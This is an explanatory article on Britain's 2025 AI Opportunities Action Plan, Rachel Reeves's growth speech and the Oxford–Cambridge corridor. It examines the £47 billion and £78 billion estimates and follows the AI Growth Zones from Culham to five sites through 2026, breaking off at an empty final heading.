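# Rachel Reeves's January 2025 growth speech, the AI Opportunities Action Plan and AI Growth Zones

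## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Treasury's search for growth, July 2024 to January 2025

In January 2025 the British government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an independent report by the technology investor Matt Clifford on making artificial intelligence (AI) a source of economic growth. One of its 50 recommendations was to create AI Growth Zones, where the government would help companies build large data centres (buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including AI) by making it easier to get planning approval and electricity. On 29 January, sixteen days after the plan came out, Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), gave a speech on growth that presented the first zone as part of a wider investment plan for Oxford and Cambridge. Reeves held the post from July 2024 until the summer of 2026 and kept making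 the case for AI until she left.

Rachel Reeves took over the Treasury after Labour won the election of 4 July 2024. The new government's programme had five "missions", the first of which was to achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. In her Mais Lecture of March 2024, while still in opposition, Reeves had argued that productivity, meaning output per hour worked, had grown weakly since the 2008 financial crisis. She also said that Britain invested too little, and blamed much of that on political instability and a slow planning system. She proposed that an active state work with business to produce growth that withstands shocks, an approach she called securonomics.

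The International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw much the same problem. Its *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024) put Britain's long-run potential growth at 1.3% a year, pointed to "an extended period of chronic under-investment", and called for looser planning rules. It treated AI as a possible extra gain whose size was highly uncertain. Later figures from the Office for National Statistics show that GDP rose by 1.1% in 2024, while GDP per head stayed flat after falling by 1% in 2023. Public debt stood above 90% of GDP, so Reeves had little room to raise growth through public spending. AI was bound to appeal to her because private firms would pay to install it.

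### The plan and the reply

Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the plan, rather than the Treasury. He announced it three weeks after the election in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), and asked for recommendations by September. Whittaker, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*, describes Clifford, the plan's author, as co-founder and chair of Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-ups, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research for the state. On publication day Clifford also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, which gave him a role in carrying out his own independent report.

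The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations in three parts. Thirty concern the foundations for AI: computing power, data, skills and regulation. They include creating a National Data Library, which would start by opening at least five valuable public datasets to researchers, and training tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. Nineteen concern the adoption of AI by firms and public services. Clifford wanted the government to look for promising uses, try them on a small scale and spread the ones that worked. He also wanted it to use its own purchasing to help young companies. The third part, on home-grown AI firms, has a single recommendation, for a unit called UK Sovereign AI that could invest in companies, find them computing power and data, and bring founders to Britain. Clifford modelled it on the industrial planners of 1960s Japan and Singapore.

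The plan's headline commitment was to expand compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Clifford asked for the AI Research Resource, the public machines that academics and small firms can use, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed that each pound spent on AI chips would by then buy eight times as much computing, so the chips for a twentyfold expansion would cost about two and a half times the original outlay. The expansion was far smaller than the growth he assumed in demand for compute, which was fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and he described it as a need to "run to stand still". Ministers, who had cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh the previous summer, agreed to the target and promised a new machine that would double existing capacity. Clifford expected publicly controlled compute to be the smallest share of what the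 country used, and private data centres would have to supply most of the rest.

Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, said the government would take forward all 50 recommendations. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) agrees to 47 of them. Ministers "partially" agreed to recommendation 13, to create a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, but promised only to consider what role the state might play. They also partially agreed to recommendation 21, on using the immigration system to attract graduates of the world's leading AI universities, and replied that such people could already apply for other visas. They neither accepted nor rejected recommendation 24, on loosening copyright rules for text and data mining, and referred to an open consultation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*, reported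 that talk of accepting all 50 had left some rights holders wondering whether anyone would heed their replies to the consultation.

In some of the 47 agreements, the government also promised less than Clifford had requested. He wanted a ten-year investment commitment for AI infrastructure, but ministers committed to a ten-year "roadmap". He wanted to require every regulator to publish a yearly account of how it had helped AI innovation, but departments would instead "request" one from regulators with significant AI activity. He wanted government AI specialists to be paid at least 75% of the private rate, but the government did not mention pay in its reply on hiring.

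### How a growth zone was meant to work

A company that wants to build a data centre in Britain needs land, planning consent and a lot of electricity. Local authorities decide planning applications largely case by case, in a system that the IMF's staff described as "highly localized and discretionary", and a refusal or long delay can stop a project. The company also needs a grid connection with enough capacity. A data centre of 100 megawatts (MW) draws about as much power as 300,000 British homes use on average, and few places can supply that without new lines or substations. Until it has secured both consent and a connection, the company has money tied up in the project and no opening date.

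Clifford proposed that the government choose former industrial towns and stretches of coastal Scotland with existing energy capacity, and land the state already owned, such as Culham in Oxfordshire, which the government named as the first zone. Ministers would secure the local authority's support, streamline the planning decision and speed up the supply of clean power. A private developer would then pay for the building and the machines. In return, the public might get computing capacity reserved for its own use, as the government intended at Culham, along with local jobs and better energy infrastructure.

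He expected private capital to follow because developers were already searching the world for land and power, and would go where they could get both soonest. On this view, the state's main role was to help them get both sooner, which suited a government short of cash. Ministers had some evidence of demand, counting more than £25 billion of private data-centre investment announced since July 2024. But an official designation could only speed up decisions, not produce electricity, so much depended on choosing sites that already had spare capacity.

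The January texts left most details of how the zones would work unsettled. Clifford wrote that zones "could" introduce faster planning approvals. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, promised builders grid connections "at speed". Neither gave a target time for a planning decision or a connection. The government said that by spring 2025 it would set out how it would choose further zones, after working with the National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans the electricity system. In the Commons, Kyle said he wanted places that had suffered deindustrialisation to benefit most, but the choice of Oxfordshire for the first zone fits poorly with that aim.

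### The £47 billion

To make the case for growth, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain embraced it fully. It put the value of such gains at up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Kyle had quoted the same 1.5% in July 2024, on the day he commissioned Clifford, so the figure is an estimate of what AI might do for an economy like Britain's, not of what the 50 recommendations would achieve.

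The estimate comes from a box in the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), where the economist Marina Tavares reported results from a model fitted to the UK. In the model, AI takes over some tasks from workers, makes other workers better at theirs, and can raise productivity across the whole economy, which draws in investment. In the first of two scenarios, AI gives strong help to the jobs it complements, and output ends up almost 10% higher. The second adds an economy-wide productivity boost, and output ends up 16% higher, with most of the gain arriving in the first ten years. Spread over a decade, these gains come to roughly 0.9% and 1.5% a year. The IMF gave this range for Britain, and the government quoted the upper figure.

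A rough calculation reproduces the £47 billion. The IMF's 2024 figures for population and GDP per head imply an economy of about $3.3 trillion, or £2.7 trillion at the exchange rate of the time, and 1.5% of that is £40 billion. If the economy then grows by 2.8% a year (the IMF's 1.3% plus the 1.5 points from AI), 1.5% of GDP averages about £47 billion over the following ten years. Officials probably used a similar calculation, though the press release did not show their working and a note at the end said the £47 billion was "not an official IMF estimate".

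If so, AI would raise annual output by a further £47 billion each year. By the tenth year, the country would be producing about £470 billion a year more than it would have without AI. That would more than double Britain's long-run growth rate. The trade site Channelweb, in *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity*, reported the £47 billion as the benefit "over a decade", which is a very large mistake but an easy one to make from the official wording.

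In the 16% scenario, total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain) rises by only about 4%. Much of the remainder has to come from firms investing heavily in new capital, so "fully embraced" is a demanding condition. A later IMF staff paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate of 0.1 to 0.5% a year for total factor productivity alone, which is consistent with the older 4% over a decade but far below the headline 1.5%. Across the studies it reviewed, the gain over ten years ranged from below 1% to 35%. The Treasury kept both the figure and its condition. In July 2025 Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told the House of Lords that AI could add up to 1.5 points a year "if we embrace it fully and safely" (Parallel Parliament, *Business*, 2025).

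Clifford wrote that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, a figure from the consultancy Public First's study of Google's impact in Britain. He did not use the £47 billion estimate. Both estimates concern the use of AI, not the effect of building data centres. A firm in Leeds can use an AI model that runs in Virginia. Bellon and colleagues found that differences in skills explained more of the variation in adoption between countries than infrastructure did, though infrastructure mattered too. The growth zones could bring construction work, investment and some security of supply, but the larger potential gains depended on the plan's measures to increase adoption.

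The gains in Tavares's model were also uneven, at about 2% for low-income workers and almost 14% for high-income ones. In her statement for the launch, Reeves called AI "a powerful tool that will help grow our economy" and promised better living standards in every part of the country.

### What the firms pledged

The launch came with £14 billion of private investment and 13,250 jobs from three companies. The government counted this investment on top of the £25 billion announced earlier.

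| Company | Pledge | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage Data Centers | Over £12 billion on data centres across the UK | Over 11,500 |
| Nscale | $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) over three years, including a data centre at Loughton, Essex, by 2026 | No separate figure |
| Kyndryl | A technology hub in Liverpool | Up to 1,000 over three years |

More than 10,000 of Vantage's jobs were in construction over a decade. About 1,500 were permanent posts running the data centres, or one for roughly every £8 million of investment. Some of Vantage's spending also depended on planning permission and agreed dates for grid connections, the obstacles that the growth zones were supposed to remove. Part of the planned £14 billion would therefore arrive only if the policy worked.

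### Safety and regulation

Clifford put safety among the foundations for growth. He asked the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, and to decide quickly how it would regulate the most powerful models. He also asked it to fund tools for checking that AI products work as their makers claim. He wanted to keep Britain's light regulation, and if sector regulators proved too cautious, he suggested that a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could license trials of AI products, overriding the sector's rules and taking on the liability itself.

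Clifford thought the dangers of investing too little in AI were "much greater" than those of investing too much, and called the plan an asymmetric bet. In making this case, he considered the risk that progress might slow, in which case Britain would still gain from the tools it had. He did not weigh the hazards of very capable systems, although they were the reason the Safety Institute existed.

In its reply, the UK government said it would consult on a law covering the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models, and intended to put the Institute on a statutory footing. Kyle had promised both in July 2024 and said the consultation would follow "shortly", but six months later it had not begun. On the morning of the launch, Starmer said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", and criticised the previous government for concentrating on safety and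 leaving the rest to the market.

The law firm Taylor Wessing titled its briefing on the plan *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of opportunities* (2025). In the Commons debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025) reproduces, the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins argued that safety and innovation had to go together and asked what would protect the public's data. She quoted a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that there would be "no bigger roadblock" to the technology than a failure of public confidence. Kyle accepted the point about trust and promised to have safety "assured from the outset", saying that people who did not feel safe would not explore what AI could do for them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the plan "a bold approach", though his comment appeared in the government's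 own press release and his company stood to gain from the plan.

Alan Mak, for the Conservatives, pressed Kyle to rule out aligning with the European Union's AI rules, and accused ministers of publishing the plan that day to distract from a "beleaguered Chancellor". He also asked how the government would pay for 50 commitments with no new funding. Kyle gave no figure, and the government had left the question of funding to Reeves's spending review.

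## The speech of 29 January 2025 and the Oxford–Cambridge corridor

Mak's jibe about a "beleaguered Chancellor" had some basis. According to the BBC's *How quickly could Rachel Reeves' new plans boost growth?*, the economy had barely grown between the election and November 2024. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, expected growth of only 1.6% in 2029, compared with an average of 2.8% a year before the 2008 crisis. On 29 January Reeves went to a Siemens Healthineers site in Oxfordshire to explain how she planned to raise growth.

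In *Chancellor vows to go further and faster to kickstart economic growth*, Reeves (2025) returned to the argument of her 2024 Mais Lecture that the problem lay on the supply side, meaning the economy's capacity to produce rather than people's willingness to buy. She argued that the government should therefore find the barriers businesses faced and remove them one at a time.

She proposed to do this through stability, reform and investment. Stable public finances would let firms plan ahead, and reform would make it easier for them to trade, raise money and build. With both in place, firms would invest more, which would raise productivity and eventually wages. Most of her examples concerned building. She complained about a £100 million tunnel to protect bats from the HS2 railway, and promised to limit the use of the courts to delay large projects. She also backed a third runway at Heathrow,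 which took most of the headlines. The state would also invest 2.6% of GDP a year, compared with the 1.9% the previous government had planned.

The argument did not fit easily with her October 2024 Budget, which had raised employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages. Reeves admitted that the rise had "consequences on business and beyond", but said that failing to repair the public finances would have cost more.

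Reeves set out a theory of what held growth back, but said much less about how much each barrier mattered, and therefore which to remove first. She put a figure on the gain in national output for only two measures, the Heathrow runway (0.43% of potential GDP by 2050) and the plan for Oxford and Cambridge.

### Five mentions of AI

Reeves mentioned AI five times in the published text of the speech, from which the government removed the party-political passages. She first named it, alongside life sciences, as a field in which Britain was at the forefront. She then listed it among the early priorities of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a new body meant to speed up the approval of new technologies. She said ministers had opened up the planning system for "data centres driving the AI revolution", and included AI among the sectors for which they had already set out reforms. Finally, in a single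 sentence on Culham, she said a new AI Growth Zone there would speed up planning approvals for data centres.

Reeves did not name Clifford's plan, use the £47 billion estimate or mention AI's risks. She also did not talk about firms or hospitals using AI, although most of the potential gain lay in adoption. In keeping with the speech's focus on planning, she treated AI as another industry that needed land and permission, and two of her five mentions of it were about getting data centres built.

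Reeves had no new AI policy to announce, as the Culham zone dated from the plan's launch on 13 January. The day before the speech, the government published a press release, *Reeves: I am going further and faster to kick start the economy*, in which she invited councils and companies to express interest in further zones. Officials deleted that passage on the day of the speech. A note near the end of the press release credited the "AI Action Plan" with the idea of the zones.

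### What the corridor needed

Culham came near the end of a list of measures for the Oxford–Cambridge Growth Corridor, the area between the two cities that includes Milton Keynes and Bedford. Reeves thought the corridor could become "Europe's Silicon Valley". She argued that companies already wanted to be there, but their staff could not find affordable homes or travel easily between the towns. Each measure addressed a shortage of this kind.

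| Measure | Constraint |
|---|---|
| East West Rail, with Oxford–Milton Keynes trains starting in 2025 | Oxford to Cambridge took over two and a half hours by train, and Bedford and Milton Keynes had no direct service to Cambridge |
| A main-line station at Tempsford, three to five years sooner than planned | Too few affordable homes, and too few places with the transport to support new ones |
| Nine reservoirs, including one in the Fens and one near Abingdon | Too little water for new development |
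| 4,500 homes at Cambridge, with schools, offices and laboratories | Objections from the Environment Agency over water scarcity |
| An innovation hub in central Cambridge | Too little space for young science companies to work near investors and each other |
| Culham AI Growth Zone | Slow planning approval for data centres |
| Lord Vallance, the science minister, as champion | No one person responsible for a plan that crossed many councils and departments |

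Several of these projects depended on one another. Tempsford lies where the planned East West Rail line will cross the main line from London to the north. A station there could open early for trains to London, but the promised half-hour journey to Cambridge required the new line. The homes at Cambridge had stalled because there was not enough water. The Environment Agency withdrew its objections after ministers intervened, although it would be years before any new reservoir could fill.

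Vallance's appointment was a response to the project's history. Reeves dated the "Ox Cam arc" to 2003, and governments of different parties had since taken it up and dropped it. A company choosing a site for a laboratory it would use for thirty years had little reason to trust the latest version. Some of the package predated the speech. Contractors had started work on the road between Milton Keynes and Cambridge in December 2023, and the Health Secretary had announced the priority for Cambridge's cancer hospital nine days before Reeves spoke.

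### The £78 billion

Reeves said the corridor "could add up to £78 billion to the UK economy by 2035". The estimate came from Public First, the consultancy whose work for Google was the source of Clifford's £400 billion figure. This time its client was the Oxford-Cambridge Supercluster Board, a group of 45 businesses, universities and investors that campaigns for the area. Bater (2025) named the supercluster as the client in *Public First research used by Chancellor to drive new OxCam growth strategy*, but did not say who paid for the research. Many of the Board's members stood to gain from public investment in the corridor.

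The £78 billion is the total extra output over ten years. It averages less than £8 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP. The BBC reported that the same analysis put the gain at £25 billion a year by 2035, roughly 1% of GDP. If the extra output rose in a straight line to £25 billion, the ten-year total would be well over £120 billion. The lower total means that the gains start very small and mostly arrive in the last few years, so a short delay would push much of the gain outside the ten-year period.

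Reeves left out the word "cumulative", though the Board's chair, Andy Williams, used it in the government's press release. Bater wrote that £78 billion would pay for the government's hospital-building programme three times over. But the £78 billion is economic output, most of which goes to workers and companies. The government collects a little over a third of national output in tax, so the tax on it would pay for the programme about once.

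Public First used a model to estimate what the region could produce if drivers of growth, such as skilled workers, research and investment, increased. The Supercluster Board and its partners later adopted figures from the report as targets in *Vision for the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor* (2026). They want growth in the number of skilled workers to rise from 2.77% to 6% by 2030 and stay there, and growth in start-up creation to rise from 1% to 5%. They also want 160,000 additional jobs by 2035. The area added 125,000 jobs in the decade or so after 2015, according to Oxford-Cambridge Supercluster's *The Economic Power of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor* (2026).

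The target for venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, is harder to believe. The Board wants an additional £105 billion by 2035, which is more than the extra output it expects over the same period. Oxford and Cambridge together attract about 9% of Britain's venture capital, according to *This is the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor*, a UK government prospectus for investors from October 2025. At the national rate of investment in 2025, that is roughly £1.5 billion a year, and the target implies another £10 billion a year.

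The Board's other estimates show how much the result depends on the assumptions. In July 2024 it claimed a benefit of up to £50 billion a year by 2030, according to the BBC's *Oxford-Cambridge region should be science 'jewel'*. Six months later its estimate was half that, by 2035. *Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor Economic Insights*, by Ermer and Clayton (2026), two analysts at the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Combined Authority, cites the Board's most ambitious scenario as £51 billion of extra GDP by 2050.

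### How big is the corridor now?

People also quote very different figures for the area's current output. The larger one, £143 billion, is its gross value added (GVA, the value of what an area produces minus the cost of the inputs it buys) in 2023. Ermer and Clayton counted 18 council areas, from West Oxfordshire to Peterborough and the Fens, which together produced 6.8% of England's output. The smaller figure, £42 billion, cannot cover the same area. It probably covers only the main cities and their surroundings, since Oxford, Cambridge and Milton Keynes alone produce somewhat more than £30 billion, judging by their populations and output per head.

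Reeves's argument that the corridor is a very productive place that has run out of room depends on where the boundary is drawn. It holds for the best-known cities: Cambridge produced £59,348 per head in 2023, compared with £36,632 for England. But Fenland, also in the corridor, produced £21,896. Across all 18 areas, output per hour worked was £39.84, about 5% below the English average, though London pulls that average up. Moving a worker into the corridor therefore makes the country more productive only if the job is in one of its stronger parts.

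Building's *Ministers pledge to double the size of the Oxford-Cambridge economy* reported the £78 billion alongside a pledge to double the area's output by 2035. Doubling requires growth of about 7% a year for a decade. An extra £25 billion a year would add only about a sixth to an economy of £143 billion, which casts doubt on the pledge.

### Reactions

Businesses and universities in the area were delighted, and the government's press release carried many of their statements. Steve Bates of the UK BioIndustry Association said that infrastructure was key to his sector's success. A representative of the Arc Universities Group, which brings together the area's universities, discussed the lobbying openly in *Rachel Reeves and the Oxford-Cambridge Arc*, a guest post for the Higher Education Policy Institute. The representative wrote that "the private sector voice" had got the message through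 to Reeves, and expected the project to produce results in 30 to 50 years.

Ben Caswell, an economist at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, told the BBC that big infrastructure projects typically deliver growth over 10 to 20 years, and that their effect during construction is too small to show up in headline GDP. He expected a lasting gain once they were finished. The corridor could therefore be a sound investment and still add almost nothing to growth before the next election.

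Liz Leffman, the leader of Oxfordshire County Council, particularly welcomed the money for East West Rail because it would improve connections, according to the council's *Council responds to Chancellor's announcement on Oxford to Cambridge growth corridor* (2025). The BBC's *Oxbridge growth corridor 'to add £78bn to economy'* reported that the county's Liberal Democrat MPs also supported the railway but wanted urgent work on sewage, doctors' surgeries and the electricity grid. Lisa Warne of the countryside charity CPRE called the package "a rehash of old policies" and wanted new building limited to land that had already been developed. Opponents of the Abingdon reservoir said that water companies should fix their leaks first.

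Others objected on behalf of the rest of the country. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, called on the government to extend the approach to other regions. Tom Cannon, replying to the universities' post, argued that the wider South East already received a disproportionate share of public research money, and that land, construction and wages cost more around Oxford and Cambridge, which implies that the same money would buy more research in Manchester.

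Reeves had tried to pre-empt this in the speech. Before turning to Oxford and Cambridge, she discussed rail improvements across the Pennines, a mass transit system for West Yorkshire and the redevelopment around Old Trafford in Manchester. She also promised to review the Green Book, the Treasury's rules for appraising public investment, so that projects outside London and the South East would be assessed fairly.

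Reeves (2026) gave a fuller answer fourteen months later in *Mais Lecture 2026*. She rejected the idea that investment in one part of the country came at the expense of another, and called an overheating South East and an underperforming North "two sides of the same coin". She said that raising productivity in the northern city regions to the national average would make the economy £40 billion bigger. That is more than the £25 billion a year that Public First expected from the corridor by 2035. Her reply shows that both regions are worth backing, but not why Oxford and Cambridge should have come first.

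### From promises to building sites

The spending review of June 2025 confirmed £2.5 billion for East West Rail. That October, ministers added a package of over £500 million, set out in the UK government's *Jobs, homes and better transport links for the Oxford Cambridge Growth Corridor*. Up to £400 million of it was for homes and infrastructure in Cambridge. The package also included £15 million for the innovation hub, and funding to reopen the Cowley branch line in Oxford to passengers after 60 years. Alongside it, the Ellison Institute of Technology announced a £10 billion expansion in Oxford over a decade.

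In her March 2026 lecture, mainly on AI, the regions and Europe, Reeves doubled the £400 million to £800 million, which would now pay for land and infrastructure around both cities, according to the UK government's *Oxford-Cambridge corridor to be UK's "Silicon Valley"*. She also proposed a development corporation for Greater Oxford. Ministers were already consulting on one for Greater Cambridge. A development corporation is a public body that can assemble land, plan a large area as a whole and reinvest the proceeds in it. The government cited Canary Wharf and the Olympic site at Stratford as precedents. Reeves said the state was ready to force a sale where landowners held out for unreasonable prices.

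By 2026 the state itself was preparing to buy the land. This went further than Reeves's January 2025 speech, in which she mostly talked about removing obstacles so that private developers could build.

In a speech at a conference with the Supercluster Board on 3 June 2026 (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the Scientific Superpower Conference*), Reeves conceded that "progress hasn't always felt as fast as it needs to be", that planning had often taken far too long and that infrastructure had not always kept up. She announced that Homes England, the government's housing agency, would buy the airfield at Cambridge East with the developer Hill Group, and that a new entrance to Bletchley station would improve access to East West Rail. The government was also setting up the Greater Cambridge corporation. She called these "concrete steps", though none was yet complete.

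She also told the conference that 30% of the corridor's jobs were in knowledge-intensive sectors, nearly three times the national average. The Supercluster Board's January figures were 14% for its region and 9% nationally, a far smaller lead. The two sources must define the sectors or the area differently.

Progress on building work by mid-2026 supports her admission. In January 2025 she had promised trains between Oxford and Milton Keynes within the year, but she did not list them among the corridor's achievements in June 2026. According to the UK government's updated prospectus, *This is the Oxford to Cambridge Growth Corridor* (2026), Cambridge South station, which serves the city's biomedical campus, had been delayed from early 2026 to June. Tempsford was one of the sites in a consultation on new towns. The search for contractors and investors for the reservoir near Abingdon, by then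 called White Horse, was about to begin, and the road to Cambridge was due in 2027. The finished buildings in the prospectus, such as the first laboratories at Oxford North and a new home for Cambridge's physicists, belonged to projects that began before Reeves's speech. At Culham, officials were still preparing to invite companies to take part.

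## The AI Growth Zones in practice, from Culham to five sites, 2025 to 2026

Culham came first because the state already owned the land and the site had a very large, unused electricity connection. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body for fusion research, runs the Culham Campus, a few miles south of Oxford. For forty years its main machine was the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment that drew huge bursts of power. JET stopped in December 2023, but its grid connection remained.

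UKAEA was looking for new users before ministers commissioned Clifford's plan. UKAEA's *Partnership opportunity for a Mission led AI & Simulation Supercomputing Centre* (2024), a notice to suppliers dated 16 July, offered plots of up to 38,000 square metres for data centres. It listed the available power supply as 575 MW at peak but only 144 MW in steady use. The lower figure is the relevant one because a data centre runs day and night, while JET ran for seconds at a time. UKAEA thought it could supply 100 MW of steady power, with a backup connection, by mid-2026. When the government named the site an AI Growth Zone in January 2025, UKAEA was already marketing it for data centres.

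In its response to Clifford, the UK government said the Culham data centre would begin at 100 MW, with plans to reach 500 MW. Since 500 MW is more than three times the steady power supply remaining from JET, the expansion would probably need new grid capacity. The government made the zone conditional on a partnership with a private company that would benefit the local area and UKAEA's fusion work.

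### The search for a partner

Three days after the plan came out, UKAEA published *Long Term Strategic Investment Partnership Opportunity* (2025), seeking an investor to pay for the expansion of the whole campus. A month later, it added the data centre to the proposal in *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025). UKAEA would release about ten acres and the first 100 MW, and expected up to 20 MW of that, or equivalent services, to be available for fusion and other research. It invited companies to an information day in March and planned to publish a contract notice on 1 May.

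In June, UKAEA appointed SUB1 as an adviser (Addison, 2025, *Data centre developer SUB1 enlisted*). Although SUB1 develops data centres on brownfield land, its own announcement quotes a UKAEA director who calls it "our consultant", and UKAEA still needed someone to pay for the building.

In August, UKAEA's *Invitation to Express Interest* started another round. The ten acres were now a minimum, and UKAEA was considering whether to allow proposals of up to 500 MW. Companies had until 15 September to reply, and UKAEA planned to invite them to the next stage in October 2025. In 2026 officials were still preparing that invitation. UKAEA does not appear to have named a commercial developer by December 2026, and there is no sign of planning consent. *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026), a 30 November survey by the local news site Oxford Clarion, still lists Culham among the county's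 three "proposed" data centres.

The electricity also looks late. In December 2025 UKAEA was still looking for contractors for electrical work at Culham. Its business plan for 2026 to 2029 appears to schedule a new high-voltage substation for 2027/28 and full operation of the new grid equipment for 2028/29. If the data centre depends on these works, the 100 MW that UKAEA had offered for mid-2026 has slipped by a year or two, which is a serious problem for a zone promoted as already having power.

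### Sunrise

The zone has a supercomputer, Sunrise, which the government announced in March 2026. According to the UK government's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*, it cost £45 million, draws 1.4 MW and will simulate problems such as turbulence in the hot gas inside a fusion machine. The government aimed to have it working in June, but Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) gives a start date of October.

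Sunrise had run by June 2026, when TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, placed it 67th with a measured speed of about 35 petaflops (35 million billion calculations a second). It is less clear whether researchers are using it routinely. In September UKAEA agreed with a fusion laboratory in Princeton to explore linking their machines, but UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) did not say that Sunrise had entered service, and UKAEA does not seem to have announced this since.

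It is also unclear where Sunrise is, and the first AI Growth Zone's first computer may well be outside the zone. TOP500 lists it at Culham, but AMD, which made its chips, places the systems ranked 67th and 68th at the University of Cambridge. Cambridge operates Sunrise on UKAEA's behalf, according to UKAEA's *SUNRISE*. In February 2026 UKAEA also awarded Dell an £8.4 million contract to host computer equipment off-site, but did not name Sunrise in the award notice (UKAEA 2026).

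Sunrise, a research computer, uses 1.4% of the 100 MW planned for the data centre's first phase and less than 0.3% of the full 500 MW. But its makers rate it at 6.76 exaflops for AI work, and the UK government put its AI compute capacity at 21 exaflops in 2025. If the two figures use the same measure, Sunrise alone adds about a third to that capacity.

But Sunrise is a publicly funded research machine, and the zone was supposed to attract private money. UKAEA's business plan allocates £125 million of public funds to the Culham zone, made up of the £45 million for Sunrise and £80 million for other fusion computing and preparations. The plan also combines delivering the zone and starting up Sunrise into a single target, so UKAEA could report success without a commercial data centre.

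### Five zones on paper

By the end of January 2026 the government had designated four more zones. The table lists the main promises ministers and companies made when announcing each one.

| Zone | Designated | Main private plans | Jobs promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire (Culham) | January 2025 | No developer chosen | No figure |
| North East England | September 2025 | £10 billion campus at Blyth (Blackstone); Stargate UK at Cobalt Park (OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia) | Over 5,000 |
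| North Wales | November 2025 | Sites on Anglesey and at Trawsfynydd, with developers still to come | About 3,450 |
| South Wales | November 2025 | £10 billion, led by Vantage | Over 5,000 |
| Lanarkshire | January 2026 | £8.2 billion (DataVita and CoreWeave) | About 3,400 |

In its January 2026 progress report, the UK government said the five zones were "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". The investment total equals the sum promised for Blyth, South Wales and Lanarkshire, so it seems to include nothing for Culham or North Wales. The wording also suggests that the money had already arrived. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, from Parliament's science advisers at POST, more carefully called the investment "planned" and the jobs "expected". The government gave no figure for what companies had spent. It said that taking the zones "from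 designation to delivery" was a task for the year ahead, and set up a unit to help developers find power, planning consent and customers.

The clearest sign of progress since then is in Lanarkshire. In August 2026 the government announced £300 million of investment in the zone and a Scottish base for Dell (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). This investment is firmer than a pledge made at a launch, but it is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion.

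There is less evidence for the North East. In November 2026 the House of Commons Library was still describing what the Blyth campus "could" hold. Neither the government's January account of the zones nor the Library's November summary mentions Stargate UK, the project with the most famous name attached to it. The omission doesn't prove that the project stalled, but ministers would have had good reason to publicise construction if it were under way.

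In the same progress report, the government said it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions" in the plan. Some of these were substantial. AI now helped to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, and a new supercomputer, Isambard-AI, was running in Bristol. But the government was measuring its progress against its own commitments, and in several cases it had promised less than Clifford asked for. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the result "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus, and said the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

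### What designation came to mean

In January 2025 the government promised to help the zones but gave few details. It set these out in a policy paper that November. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a summary of the paper by the law firm CMS, lists the three barriers that the government aimed to lower: planning consent, grid connections and energy prices.

An AI Growth Zone must now be able to support data centres of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Culham may not meet this requirement, since UKAEA gave 500 MW as the most it might allow there.

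Zones get priority for grid connections, so a data centre that is ready to build is less likely to lose years in the queue behind other projects. Zones in Scotland and North East England also get cheaper electricity, because Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to the south can carry, and wind farms are paid to switch off. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use that power. Culham is south of it, and the January report mentions no discount for Culham or Wales.

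Councils in England must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres in planning decisions. Developers can also opt to have a minister decide their application instead of the council, under the regime for nationally significant infrastructure. The rule on councils doesn't apply in Wales or Scotland, where three of the five zones are.

In Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that each zone would receive £5 million for local skills and AI adoption. English councils would also keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. A council could therefore gain substantial revenue from an expensive data centre that employs few people.

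The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 extended this bargain. It asks developers to meet tests on environmental standards, investment in skills and other benefits to local people. In return, the government will help "strategic" data centres that meet the tests get a grid connection sooner. "Exceptionally strategic" ones may generate their own power on site, for instance with gas turbines, while they wait. Collins (*UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, 2026) presented the covenant as compulsory, but Clark and colleagues describe it as voluntary. The difference may be small for a developer waiting for a grid connection, since refusing the covenant means giving up the faster one.

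### The national sum

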